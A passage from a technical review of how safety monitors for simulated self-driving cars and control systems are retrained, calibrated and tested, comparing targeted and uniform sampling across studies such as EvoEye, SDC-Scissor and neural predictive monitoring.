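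**The monitor may overfit to a few scenarios.** Scenarios sampled close together can fill the training set with variations on one cut-in. Typically, the monitor's error then falls on the training runs but not on new runs from the same region. If the error falls on new runs there but rises elsewhere, the monitor has learned that region at the expense of the rest of the space. To tell these problems apart, developers need test runs both near the known blind spots and across the whole space. Stocco and Tonella suggest keeping an archive of older data so that the latest examples don't dominate, and reducing the training set to its most representative examples as it grows.

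**The labels may become skewed towards crashes.** A search that finds many missed crashes raises the share of unsafe frames, and a monitor trained on these frames will give higher risk scores overall. Suppose the share doubles from 3.1% to 6.2%, but safe and unsafe frames each look the same as before. The odds that a frame is unsafe then rise by a factor of about 2.07. A frame with a correct risk score of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. After retraining, its odds become 0.52 and its score rises to 0.34, even though the situation is no more dangerous.

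AUROC can't reveal this problem, because this kind of shift doesn't change how the frames are ranked. Developers can detect it by looking for a rise in false alarms at the old threshold. They can then correct the scores by dividing the odds by 2.07, or set a new threshold.

If nearly all the new runs in a region end in a crash, the monitor may learn to warn whenever it recognizes that type of situation, without learning what separates a crash from a near miss. Correcting the scores wouldn't help, because the monitor would rank safe runs in that region too high. The remedy is to include safe runs from the same region and to check the false alarm rate there separately.

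**The old threshold may no longer be right after retraining.** Risk scores can shift even if the share of crashes stays the same, so Stocco and Tonella's method recalculates the threshold from the new reconstruction errors each time. But in their experiments they kept the old threshold to measure the effect of retraining, so those results don't show how many false alarms a recalibrated monitor would raise.

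Jadhav and colleagues adjust the threshold $\tau$ continually, but only after successful runs:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.05\,(A - 0.1)$$

$A$ is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm during the run and 0 if it didn't, and 0.1 is the target false alarm rate. Each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold settles where about one in ten successful runs has an alarm.

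Leaving failed runs out of the threshold updates is essential. In one set of simulated tasks, a monitor that followed this rule raised alarms in 8.2% of successful runs and 94.1% of failed ones. When the researchers also updated the threshold after failed runs, correct alarms raised it too. The false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor detected only 29.4% of failures.

In EvoEye, Cheng and colleagues do all the retraining in simulation and freeze the monitor before deployment, which avoids the risks of learning on the road. Developers have time to test each new version, but a frozen monitor can't adapt if the driving system changes.

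### When the driving system changes

Improving a driving system can make its monitor less effective, because the easy failures disappear first and the remaining ones may be those the monitor can't detect. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this can happen in practice in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*.

The drivers were five versions of one neural network, saved as it was trained to drive in CARLA. The monitor was an ordinary program that used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake, and it stayed the same throughout. Each driver faced the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

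The researchers first let each driver run without the monitor. If it crashed, they replayed its recorded actions and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds. They called the share of crashes it prevented its coverage. The crash rate of the whole vehicle is then

$$\text{crashes with monitor} = \text{crashes without monitor} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

The table compares three of the five versions in normal traffic and two of them with twice as many other vehicles.

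| | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | | |
| Version 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | | |
| Version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when driving alone, but 18% more often with the monitor. In normal traffic, the monitor would have needed at least 59% coverage for version 5 to make the vehicle safer, and it had 57%. That difference is too small to mean much on its own, but coverage was lower with version 5 at every level of traffic.

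A developer who assumed that the coverage measured with version 2 still applied to version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The measured rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

These numbers are weak evidence about real cars, as Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge. Even their best driver crashed about every three and a half kilometres in normal traffic without the monitor, and all five versions came from a single training process. The tests also left out crashes caused by needless braking. The results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

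A later robotics study, *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect with a less worrying outcome. A simulated robot arm learned to put a cube in a tray, while a fixed image-reading model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among failures in which the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor, the share that the judge mistook for successes rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. But failures became so rare that these mistakes fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts.

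The main reason seems to be that the tray's rim hid the gap under the cube when the gripper held it low. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures below the rim and none of the 160 above it. Training had increased the share of these failures that were below the rim from 31.3% to 52.6%, so the mix was harder for the judge, which had not changed.

Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of failures missed and the number missed per attempt. In their experiment, a developer who saw only the share could wrongly conclude that the system had become more dangerous, while one who saw only the number per attempt could overlook that the judge now missed half of these failures.

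Developers therefore have to rerun the search and retraining loop when the driving system changes. EvoEye's recorded runs contain the old version's messages and crashes, so recomputing their error scores isn't enough. Developers can reuse the scenario settings, but Apollo has to drive them again. Repeating the 107 initial highway runs and the 50 from the search would take about nine hours at the original pace.

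Those repeats would show which old blind spots remain, but the new version may fail in parts of the space where the old one drove safely, so the developers also need fresh scenarios from across the whole space, followed by new rounds of targeted sampling. The previous monitor is a sensible starting point for retraining, since training from scratch did worse in Jadhav and colleagues' robot tests. Finally, the developers should compare the old and new vehicles with their monitors active, because the new vehicle and its retrained monitor could be less safe together than the old pair, even if the new vehicle drives more safely on its own.

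## Does targeted sampling beat uniform sampling in driving tests?

Targeted sampling takes more effort to build than uniform sampling, so it has to find a monitor's failures noticeably sooner to be worthwhile. How long uniform sampling takes depends only on how common the failures are. If a share $p$ of the scenarios exposes a failure, the average wait is $1/p$ runs. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance takes

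$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs, rounded up, which is about $3/p$ when failures are rare. The last column of the table assumes the pace of EvoEye's initial highway runs, 107 in six hours.

| Share of scenarios that expose a failure | Average wait | Runs for a 95% chance | Simulation time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 20 runs | 59 | 3.3 hours |
| **1%** | 100 runs | 299 | 17 hours |
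| **0.1%** | 1,000 runs | 2,995 | 7 days |

Targeted sampling improves most on uniform sampling when failures are rare and clustered. Suppose failures fill 0.1% of the scenario space, and a sampler that has found one runs half its tests nearby, where 10% of scenarios fail, and the other half uniformly. Its rate of finding failures rises from 0.1% to about 5%, a fiftyfold gain. If failures fill 20% of the space and half the nearby scenarios fail, the same strategy raises the rate from 20% to 35%, which is less than double. A developer who can already find failures quickly has little reason to build a targeted sampler.

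Targeted sampling can take longer than uniform sampling to find the first failure. If the sampler spends half its runs in regions that don't contain the rare failure before it finds anything, the average number of runs needed to find it doubles to 2,000. Targeting finds the first failure sooner only if smaller errors nearby lead the sampler towards it, such as near misses in which the monitor's risk score is already somewhat wrong.

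### EvoEye's comparison

Cheng and colleagues compared three ways to choose new training runs for FusionMonitor: uniform sampling, AVFuzzer's genetic search for crashes, and EvoEye's own sampler, which draws some scenarios near earlier errors. Each method had five rounds of ten runs. The researchers then tested the retrained monitors on the original test set and on a "hard set" of test crashes that the initial monitor had missed. With the monitor set for a 1% false positive rate, a crash counted as missed if the monitor never warned three times in a row during the last three seconds.

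The table shows F1 at the 5% setting, averaged over three repetitions.

| | Initial monitor | Uniform sampling | AVFuzzer | EvoEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highway, test set** | 28.4% | 31.3% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| **Highway, hard set** | 36.5% | 40.7% | 42.4% | 52.1% |
| **Intersection, test set** | 64.8% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| **Intersection, hard set** | 49.9% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 62.0% |

EvoEye has the highest score in every row, but its lead over uniform sampling is small on the full test sets. On the highway, 50 uniform runs raised the score by 2.9 points, compared with 4.3 for EvoEye. At the intersection, where the initial monitor was already much better, 50 more runs made almost no difference, however the researchers chose them.

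The test-set leads over uniform sampling are small when converted to frames. On the highway, EvoEye's recall was 53.9% and uniform sampling's was 51.2%, a difference of about 40 of the 1,475 unsafe frames, which is fewer than the 59 that a single crash contributes. At the intersection, EvoEye caught about 170 more unsafe frames than uniform sampling, equivalent to roughly three crashes, but it also raised about 160 more false alarms.

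The results were similar at the stricter 1% setting. On the test sets, EvoEye's F1 was 27.5% on the highway, against 27.1% for uniform sampling, and 65.7% at the intersection, against 63.3%. On the hard sets, it was 23.3% on the highway, against 9.9%, and 20.5% at the intersection, against 18.4%.

The strongest result is therefore the one for the highway hard set, which contains only crashes that the initial monitor missed. That monitor still had a higher F1 score on the hard set (36.5%) than on the whole test set (28.4%), because the hard set has no safe runs in which false alarms would count against it. Recall is a better measure of the set's difficulty. At the 5% setting, the initial monitor caught 25.3% of the unsafe frames, compared with 28.5% after uniform sampling, 31.1% after AVFuzzer and 39.8% after EvoEye.

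The researchers chose the hard set from crashes the initial monitor got wrong. A retrained monitor was likely to do better on it whichever runs they added, because it would get some of those crashes right by luck. This inflates the gain over the initial monitor, but it doesn't favour one sampler over another.

On the intersection hard set, uniform sampling had the best AUROC (0.962) and AUPRC (0.917). EvoEye scored 0.959 and 0.904, close to the initial monitor's 0.960 and 0.902. The initial monitor's recall was only 35% despite its high AUROC, which suggests that its risk scores rose before these crashes but usually stayed below the threshold. EvoEye's F1 was better there probably because it gave higher scores before a crash, not because it was better at telling unsafe frames from safe ones.

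### Does the monitor's error guide the search?

EvoEye's sampler could beat uniform sampling for reasons other than targeting the monitor's errors. To test its parts separately, Cheng and colleagues ran one version that ignored the monitor's error and another that ignored how crowded a neighbourhood was. The table also includes uniform sampling for comparison, and all scores are for the full test sets.

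| | Highway AUROC | Highway AUPRC | Intersection AUROC | Intersection AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform sampling** | 0.862 | 0.242 | 0.964 | 0.745 |
| **EvoEye without the monitor's error** | 0.892 | 0.234 | 0.964 | 0.752 |
| **EvoEye without crowding** | 0.875 | 0.254 | 0.965 | 0.763 |
| **Full EvoEye** | 0.900 | 0.266 | 0.967 | 0.765 |

The second row most directly tests whether aiming at errors helps. On the highway, the version that ignored the monitor's error still beat uniform sampling by 3.0 points in AUROC, compared with 3.8 for the full sampler. By that measure, avoiding crowded regions mattered more than aiming at errors. The AUPRC results suggest the opposite, since the version that ignored the monitor's error did slightly worse than uniform sampling.

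At the intersection, all four versions differ by at most 0.003 in AUROC and 0.020 in AUPRC. Cheng and colleagues don't report results for these versions on the hard sets, where targeting errors should help most.

### Limits of the comparison

All these scores describe the monitor after retraining, not how many of its failures each sampler found or how many runs that took. A sampler might quickly find ten missed crashes that are so similar that retraining on them would barely improve the monitor. Another might improve the monitor without finding any new missed crashes, by supplying safe runs that correct its false alarms. Cheng and colleagues could use their existing data to count the initial monitor's failures among each sampler's 50 runs.

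Chance could also explain the smaller differences. The comparison table gives no spread, but the initial highway monitor's F1 had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across three training runs. If the retrained monitors vary as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points. EvoEye's lead over uniform sampling on the highway test set is only 1.4 points.

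EvoEye's 11.4-point F1 lead on the highway hard set is about three standard errors, although F1 probably varies more on a set with fewer crashes. Its 3.8-point lead in highway AUROC is also about three standard errors, using the initial monitor's spread of 1.6 points. These two results are the best evidence in the study that EvoEye's sampler works.

It is also unclear whether each repetition drew new scenarios or only retrained the monitor on the same ones. If the scenarios were the same, a lucky or unlucky set of 50 runs from a sampler would affect all three repetitions.

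The hard sets are small, so one or two crashes can change a score considerably. At the 1% setting with three warnings in a row, the initial monitor detected 33.3% of the 25 highway test crashes and 82.6% of the 92 intersection crashes, which leaves about 17 missed crashes on the highway and 16 at the intersection.

Missed crashes weren't rare when Cheng and colleagues drew test scenarios at random. About 17 of 100 highway runs and 16 of 177 intersection runs ended in one. Uniform sampling would therefore find one about every 6 runs on the highway and every 11 at the intersection. This leaves targeted sampling little room to find the first failure sooner, although some kinds of missed crash may be much rarer.

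By the earlier estimate, EvoEye's sampler may also have drawn only about 9 of its 50 highway scenarios near earlier runs and the rest uniformly. A few well-placed runs could help a monitor that had trained on only 33 highway crashes, but 11 points is a large lead for so few runs to produce.

There are also signs of a trade-off on the highway. At 59 unsafe frames per crash, the highway hard set contains about 980 of the test set's 1,475 unsafe frames. EvoEye caught about 110 more of these than uniform sampling did, but only 40 more across the whole test set, so it must have caught about 70 fewer in the crashes that the initial monitor had already detected. This estimate is rough because the hard set's exact size isn't published, but there was still some loss unless the hard set has fewer than about six crashes. The intersection results show no such loss compared with uniform sampling.

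AVFuzzer's results are weak evidence about crash search in general, because fifty runs allow a genetic search only a few generations and crashes were already common in both spaces. AVFuzzer still did slightly better than uniform sampling on both hard sets at the 5% setting, perhaps because additional crashes of any kind help a monitor trained on few crashes.

### Choosing tests for driving software

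Researchers have compared targeted and random testing far more often for driving systems than for monitors. The driving results are only indirect evidence about monitors, because a monitor may perfectly predict the crash that a scenario causes. They do show whether earlier runs can be used to predict where the next failure will be.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* introduced SDC-Scissor, a tool that uses features of a road's shape, such as the number and tightness of its turns, to predict whether a simulated car will leave its lane. It skips the roads that look safe. The researchers counted the tests needed to find ten failures in test collections with different failure rates.

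| Share of tests that fail | Random selection | SDC-Scissor |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 171 tests | 98.5 tests |
| **30%** | 35 tests | 19 tests |
| **50%** | 18.5 tests | 14 tests |
| **70%** | 14 tests | 11 tests |

The figures for random sampling are close to the $10/p$ tests given by the waiting-time formula. As expected, prediction saved a larger share of tests when failures were less common, with savings of 42% to 46% in the first two rows and 21% to 24% in the last two.

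In another experiment with the 5% collection, however, SDC-Scissor flagged 40 of 50 failing tests but also 260 of 809 safe ones. Only 13% of the flagged tests failed, and a developer who ran only those tests would have missed a fifth of the failures. When testing a safety monitor, the missed failures could include every test that would have revealed a particular blind spot.

The researchers also gave each method six hours to generate and run new tests. Random generation ran 472 tests and found 195 failures. A version of SDC-Scissor with a pre-trained model ran 405 tests and found 265 failures. Another version, which started with 60 tests and retrained as it went, found 256. This last result is encouraging for EvoEye because a simple model learned something useful from fewer runs than EvoEye's initial training sets contain.

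The six hours didn't include preparing the training data. For the ready-trained version, designing and building the road features took about a week, and the dataset contained about 12 hours of simulated driving. The researchers concluded that this preparation is worthwhile only over a long period of testing. It may also have to be repeated for a new driving system, because models trained on one system's results did worse on another's.

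The results for a more cautious driver suggest that rare failures are hard to predict. When the best model by F1 flagged one of that driver's tests as unsafe, it was right 22.7% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that about 18.5% of all the tests were unsafe, so the model was only slightly better than picking at random. Targeting has the most room to help when failures are rare, but the model then has the fewest examples of failure to learn from.

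A later competition gave stronger results. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools with a random selector on 36 collections of lane-keeping tests. For each collection, the tools received 80% of the tests as training data and chose from the remaining 20%. The best tool, ITS4SDC, averaged 65 seconds of simulation per failure, compared with 156 for random selection. About 80% of the tests it chose failed, compared with 38% for random selection. The other tools also beat random selection on both measures.

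The tools had four completed tests for every one they had to consider, a large advantage that a monitor developer lacks in the first rounds. The scoring also rewarded caution, because a tool could score well by picking a few obvious failures. One tool chose only 14 tests per collection on average, while the random selector chose 88. Birchler and colleagues measured the variety of the selected roads and found no clear difference among the methods, but they didn't count distinct causes of failure.

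*DreamTest* (2026) searched for failures on a budget as small as EvoEye's, checking up to 50 candidates. It guided the search with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a simulation will unfold. The method found 29% more novel failures than its strongest competitor in a parking task, 79% more with a small simulated car and 22% more with a simulated humanoid, though the humanoid result was not statistically significant. A world model could guide a search for a monitor's failures only if it reproduced the messages that the monitor reads, which is harder than predicting a crash.

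### When random testing holds up

Counting failures can exaggerate the benefit of targeting, because a search that stays near one failure will find many copies of it. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) counted both failures and kinds of failure. They trained an opposing vehicle to cause crashes in a simple highway simulator. They then replayed its manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds, chosen either with a genetic algorithm or at random.

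For one of two driving systems, the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random choice. But when the researchers grouped the failures into patterns by what had happened, the algorithm found only about 10% more patterns, and the difference was not statistically significant. About 200 failures per driving system fell into roughly 12 patterns, such as failing to brake behind a slowing car. The number of patterns matters more than the number of failures to a developer who wants to know all the ways a monitor fails.

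In some tests, targeted search did no better than random testing. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, asked how well a search covers the whole region where a system fails. They tested an industrial valet-parking system, varying the car's speed, a pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk. They also tested a network that classifies handwritten digits.

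To measure coverage, they first ran a grid of tests across the space and kept the failures as a reference set $R$. If a search finds the failures $S$, its coverage score is the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest one it found:

$$\text{CID} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\min_{s \in S} d(r,s)$$

A lower score is better. Finding twenty failures in one corner leaves most of the reference set far from any of them, while finding a few well-spread failures can lower the score.

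With three definitions of failure for each of the two systems, random testing covered the failure regions better than a standard genetic algorithm in four of the six cases and equally well in the other two. Changes that promoted variety in the algorithm's search roughly halved its disadvantage, but it still didn't beat random testing.

This is because these algorithms look for the best trade-offs between several goals, such as passing close to the pedestrian and driving fast. The best trade-offs lie along a thin edge of the failure region, so a search that finds them leaves the interior unexplored. This argument applies only partly to EvoEye, whose sampler doesn't push towards extremes and makes many uniform draws. Random testing also covers a space with three parameters much more easily than one with twenty. But a version of EvoEye's sampler that always searched around the highest error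 scores could have the same weakness.

A comparison can easily put random testing at a disadvantage. Haq and colleagues reported in 2023 that MORLOT, a search based on reinforcement learning, found more violations than random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in CARLA in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that the result depended on how the software detected collisions.

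One setting for random testing counted a collision only when the measured distance between two objects reached zero. This missed most real collisions, in which the distance came close to zero without reaching it. The other setting used the simulator's collision sensors, as MORLOT did. The table shows the average number of violations of all kinds in four hours of testing, over 20 repetitions.

| | MORLOT | Random, with collision sensors | Random, distance only |
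|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight road** | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| **Left turn** | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| **Right turn** | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same collision detection, reinforcement learning and random testing were statistically indistinguishable. Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the reinforcement learning search, giving it one goal instead of several and replacing its table of situations with a neural network that could handle continuous positions and speeds. The new version beat random testing. Reinforcement learning can therefore help with this task, but the original design had learned too little in four hours to have an advantage.

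The driving studies and the earlier Foresee results provide fairly good evidence that targeted sampling finds more failures per hour. In Foresee, choosing moments by predicted risk found more than twice as many collisions as choosing them at random. The evidence that targeting finds more kinds of failure is much weaker. A monitor developer needs to find different kinds, because twenty missed cut-ins that differ only slightly in speed are one blind spot.

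### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of targeted sampling would give every method the same initial runs, monitor and simulation time. Matching the number of runs instead would make the budgets slightly unequal, because a run ends when the car crashes, so a method that finds more crashes uses less time per run. The budget should also include any runs needed to train a filter. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues gave all methods the same number of hours, from 2.5 to 6 depending on the scenario, repeated each search six times, and counted only failures confirmed in the detailed simulator.

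EvoEye's sampler should be compared with a method that spreads runs out, as well as with uniform sampling. The version of EvoEye that ignored the monitor's error did well on one measure, so part of the benefit may come from spreading runs out. Latin hypercube sampling, which Sorokin and colleagues use to start their search, is a simple baseline of this kind. For ten runs, it divides each parameter's range into ten equal slices and samples each slice once. If EvoEye's sampler beat uniform sampling but not Latin hypercube sampling, the monitor's errors would not be contributing much.

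The test needs to measure both how quickly each sampler finds failures and how well its retrained monitor performs on new runs. For the first measurement, the researchers should count failures of the initial monitor against the number of runs and the hours used. If they counted failures of the latest monitor, a sampler that improved its monitor quickly would look worse because it would find fewer failures in later rounds. Each sampler can still retrain its own monitor to guide the search, since the initial monitor can score the recorded runs afterwards in seconds.

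All methods also need the same definition of a failure, as the MORLOT replication shows. EvoEye's rule of three warnings in a row would work for missed crashes. False alarms need their own rule, such as three warnings in a row during a safe run. Because the simulator is flaky, the researchers should rerun each apparent failure several times and report how often it recurs.

To decide which failures are distinct, Humeniuk and colleagues describe each crash as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in, braking in the same lane and a collision. The distance between two crashes is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, a cut-in followed by braking and a collision has a distance of one from braking and a collision alone. An algorithm then groups the crashes that are close together. The researchers tuned it on about 100 scenarios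 they had sorted by hand.

For a monitor, the description should also include what the monitor did, because the same cut-in could produce a late warning in one run and no warning in another. Fifty runs may be too few for this analysis. If uniform sampling finds only about eight missed crashes, they would reveal little about how many kinds there are. Several hundred runs would give a clearer answer and would also show whether targeting helps more once the common failures are known.

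The number of repetitions matters just as much. Humeniuk and colleagues repeated each search at least ten times and compared the results with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only their ranks. With three repetitions per method, that test can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if every EvoEye result beats every uniform one. Humeniuk and colleagues also report Cliff's delta, an effect size equal to the chance that a result from one method beats a result from the other, minus the reverse chance.

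Smaller differences between samplers take more repetitions to detect. If F1 has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, a study needs about 12 repetitions per sampler for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the 5% significance level. It would need about 148 to detect a difference of 1.4 points, like the one on the highway test set. At 50 runs per repetition, simulations for two samplers would take about 67 hours for the 5-point difference and 830 hours for the 1.4-point difference. The longer study is feasible, since Giamattei and colleagues spent 720 hours on their replication.

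Training the monitor many times on each set of runs would take less compute. The 4.3-point spread comes from training, which takes little compute for a network as small as FusionMonitor. Averaging ten trainings would reduce the spread to about 1.4 points without any more simulation. If training were the only source of noise, about 15 repetitions would be enough to detect the 1.4-point difference. Luck in choosing the scenarios adds noise that only new searches can average out, so the number needed would be higher.

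Researchers should test all the retrained monitors on the same test set, which nobody has used to choose settings or thresholds. It should be much larger than EvoEye's. At one missed crash in every six highway runs, collecting 100 missed crashes would take about 600 uniformly sampled runs, or 34 hours of simulation. Researchers would need to do this only once, and the safe runs among the 600 would also make a good test set for false alarms. They should report results separately for previously missed and previously detected crashes, to show whether a sampler improves detection in one group but worsens it in the other.

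Finally, the comparison should include a blind spot that is actually rare. The researchers could create one by choosing a type of crash that fills about 1% of the space and removing all similar runs from the initial training set. After confirming that the monitor misses this crash, they could measure how many runs each sampler takes to find it. Uniform sampling would need about 100 on average. If EvoEye's sampler needed about as many to find the first example but far fewer to find the next ten, it would be useful for mapping blind spots that uniform sampling had already found.

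## Retraining loops for monitors outside driving

EvoEye's highway test contains only 25 crashes, because each run takes more than three minutes. Tests on simulated control systems can be much larger, because the simulator solves a set of equations instead of rendering traffic. Researchers can label tens of thousands of cases and count a monitor's errors on 10,000 new ones.

### Searching for missed failures

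In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) trained monitors for systems that combine smooth motion with sudden switches between modes, including a quadcopter drone, a helicopter and a cruise controller. The monitor is a small neural network that reads the system's current state, such as its position and speed, and predicts whether the system could become unsafe within a set time. A single starting state therefore takes the place of a scenario.

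If a state has only one possible future, a simulator supplies the label. If it has several, the researchers use dReal, a program that reasons mathematically about all of them, and a state counts as unsafe if any of its futures is. After the first training, they look for the monitor's missed failures in a loop:

1. A genetic algorithm searches for states where the prediction is furthest from the truth.
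2. The researchers keep the missed failures it finds and discard the false alarms.
3. They retrain the network on the missed failures and search again, until the search finds none.

The genetic algorithm minimizes

$$o(s) = \frac{1}{8\,\big(F(s) - b(s)\big)^2}$$

$F(s)$ is the risk score for state $s$, and $b(s)$ is 1 if the state is really unsafe and 0 if it isn't. With a warning threshold of 0.5, a wrong prediction gets a value between 0.125 and 0.5, and a correct one gets a higher value. Like EvoEye's sampler, this search follows measured error, but it can label every state it tries because labels are quick to compute.

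For the quadcopter, the helicopter and a model of a nerve cell, the search found hundreds or thousands of missed failures at first and none after five to ten rounds. Missed failures also fell to about zero in a separate test on 10,000 states, while false alarms rose slightly. The loop worked less well for a powertrain model, where the search kept finding about 70 missed failures per round. After 150 rounds, missed failures in the separate test had only fallen from 33 to 15.

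Phan and colleagues prove that the loop will very probably remove every missed failure eventually, but the proof assumes that the search always finds a missed failure if one exists, which a genetic algorithm can't guarantee. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) replaces the search with a mathematical check that either proves that the monitor has no missed alarms or shows that it has one. The check requires a probabilistic model of the system, and its result is only as reliable as that model. Building such a model for Apollo in city traffic would be very hard.

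Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime*, learn a Markov model from data and refine it by testing whether it matches the system. They report that the resulting monitors outperform those learned from the collected data alone.

Phan and colleagues compare each network with its earlier version, so their results don't separate the benefit of the search from the benefit of extra training. Uniform sampling also eliminated most missed failures when labels were plentiful. As the training set for the helicopter grew from 20,000 to a million uniformly drawn states, missed failures fell from 84 to 4 per 10,000. For the powertrain, they fell from 128 to 33.

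Some of the remaining errors may matter little in practice. A powertrain network trained on 20,000 uniformly drawn states had 96.7% accuracy on test states drawn the same way. Accuracy was 100% when the researchers drew half the training states and all the test states according to how often a running powertrain would visit them.

### How a monitor can flag its own doubtful predictions

A running system can't wait for a simulator to check each prediction. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring* (2019), Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues therefore add a test that flags doubtful predictions, so that the system can switch to a safe back-up controller. They also use the flags to choose states for retraining.

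The test relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new prediction with the monitor's record on known cases. It produces two numbers, confidence and credibility, in six steps:

1. Split the labelled states at random, with 70% for training and 30% for calibration.
2. Train the monitor on the training states only.
3. Give each calibration state a strangeness score, which is one minus the likelihood that the monitor assigned to the true label. A confident correct prediction scores near 0, and a confident mistake scores near 1.
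4. For a new state, compute the score it would have if its true label were "safe" and the score it would have if its true label were "unsafe".
5. Turn each of these scores into a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration scores that are at least as high.
6. The larger p-value, which belongs to the predicted label, is the credibility. One minus the smaller p-value is the confidence.

If $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_q$ are the calibration scores and $\alpha^y$ is the new state's score for label $y$, the p-value is

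$$p^y = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i > \alpha^y\}| + \theta\,\big(|\{i : \alpha_i = \alpha^y\}| + 1\big)}{q+1}$$

where $\theta$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The table shows two invented cases with 999 calibration states and leaves out the tie-breaking term.

| | Clear case | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor's likelihood of "unsafe"** | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| **Score if the label is "safe"** | 0.01 | 0.40 |
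| **Calibration scores above it** | 150 | 8 |
| **Score if the label is "unsafe"** | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| **Calibration scores above it** | 1 | 5 |
| **Credibility** | 0.150 | 0.008 |
| **Confidence** | 0.999 | 0.995 |

The monitor predicts "safe" in both cases. Low credibility means the prediction is unusually uncertain for this monitor, and low confidence means the other label is also plausible. In the doubtful case, only credibility is clearly low. Confidence stays high because an accurate monitor makes so few mistakes that hardly any calibration scores are large.

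Bortolussi and colleagues informally describe confidence as the probability that the prediction is right. The doubtful case shows why this is misleading, since the monitor assigns "safe" a likelihood of only 60%.

A simple classifier then learns a cutoff for each number from the calibration states that the monitor got wrong. The monitor flags a prediction if either number falls below its cutoff. Developers can make the cutoffs stricter for missed failures than for false alarms.

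This test would miss a confident mistake, because the state in the clear case would have the same credibility and confidence even if it were really unsafe. Such mistakes were rare in the 2019 experiments. Across five systems with 10,000 test states each, the test flagged about 206 of 208 wrong predictions. The monitors had trained on about 14,000 states or more from across the whole space, so few regions were missing from their training data. A monitor trained on 107 highway runs would probably make more confident mistakes.

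The test also flagged many correct predictions. It rejected between 3.5% and 9.9% of all states, depending on the system, and the monitor's predictions were correct for more than 90% of the rejected states.

### Targeted against random retraining

To improve the monitor, Bortolussi and colleagues drew a large pool of random states, labelled only the ones that the test flagged, and retrained on those. A round has three steps:

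1. Draw 100,000 states, label the flagged ones and use them to relearn the cutoffs.
2. Draw another 200,000 states and label the ones flagged under the new cutoffs.
3. Divide these between the training and calibration sets in the original proportions, then retrain the monitor and relearn the cutoffs.

The first step is included because credibility is unstable. Most of an accurate monitor's calibration scores are close to zero, so a tiny change in a prediction can move its score past hundreds of them. Adding doubtful states fills in the higher scores, so the cutoffs then identify the areas where the monitor makes mistakes.

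For comparison, the researchers retrained another monitor on the same number of states, drawn uniformly. The table shows the number of wrong predictions per 10,000 test states, averaged over five repetitions, with missed failures in brackets.

| | States added | Before retraining | Random states | Targeted states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nerve cell** | 5,748 | 41.8 (17.2) | 29.0 (10.8) | 8.2 (5.4) |
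| **Artificial pancreas** | 6,082 | 51.2 (20.6) | 42.8 (19.4) | 10.8 (4.6) |
| **Helicopter** | 22,015 | 82.0 (33.2) | 58.2 (26.6) | 22.8 (11.6) |
| **Water tanks** | 4,130 | 18.2 (9.6) | 18.8 (10.4) | 3.8 (1.0) |
| **Cruise controller** | 2,281 | 15.2 (7.0) | 12.0 (6.0) | 3.8 (1.8) |

Across the five systems, retraining on targeted states reduced wrong predictions by 76% and missed failures by 72%, while retraining on random states reduced them by 23% and 16%. Targeted retraining also made the monitors more usable, because they then rejected 0.5% to 2.7% of states, compared with 3.9% to 7.2% after random retraining.

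This advantage is much larger and more consistent than EvoEye's, but the comparison is biased towards targeting because the researchers matched the number of states added in the third step and didn't count the labels used in the first. At the initial rejection rates, the first step would have needed about 5,700 extra labels for the nerve cell and 24,700 for the helicopter. The targeted monitors therefore used at least twice as many labels as the random ones.

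Doubling the number of random states would probably not have closed the gap. In earlier experiments by Phan and colleagues, the helicopter network needed 50 times as many uniformly sampled states to remove nearly all its missed failures.

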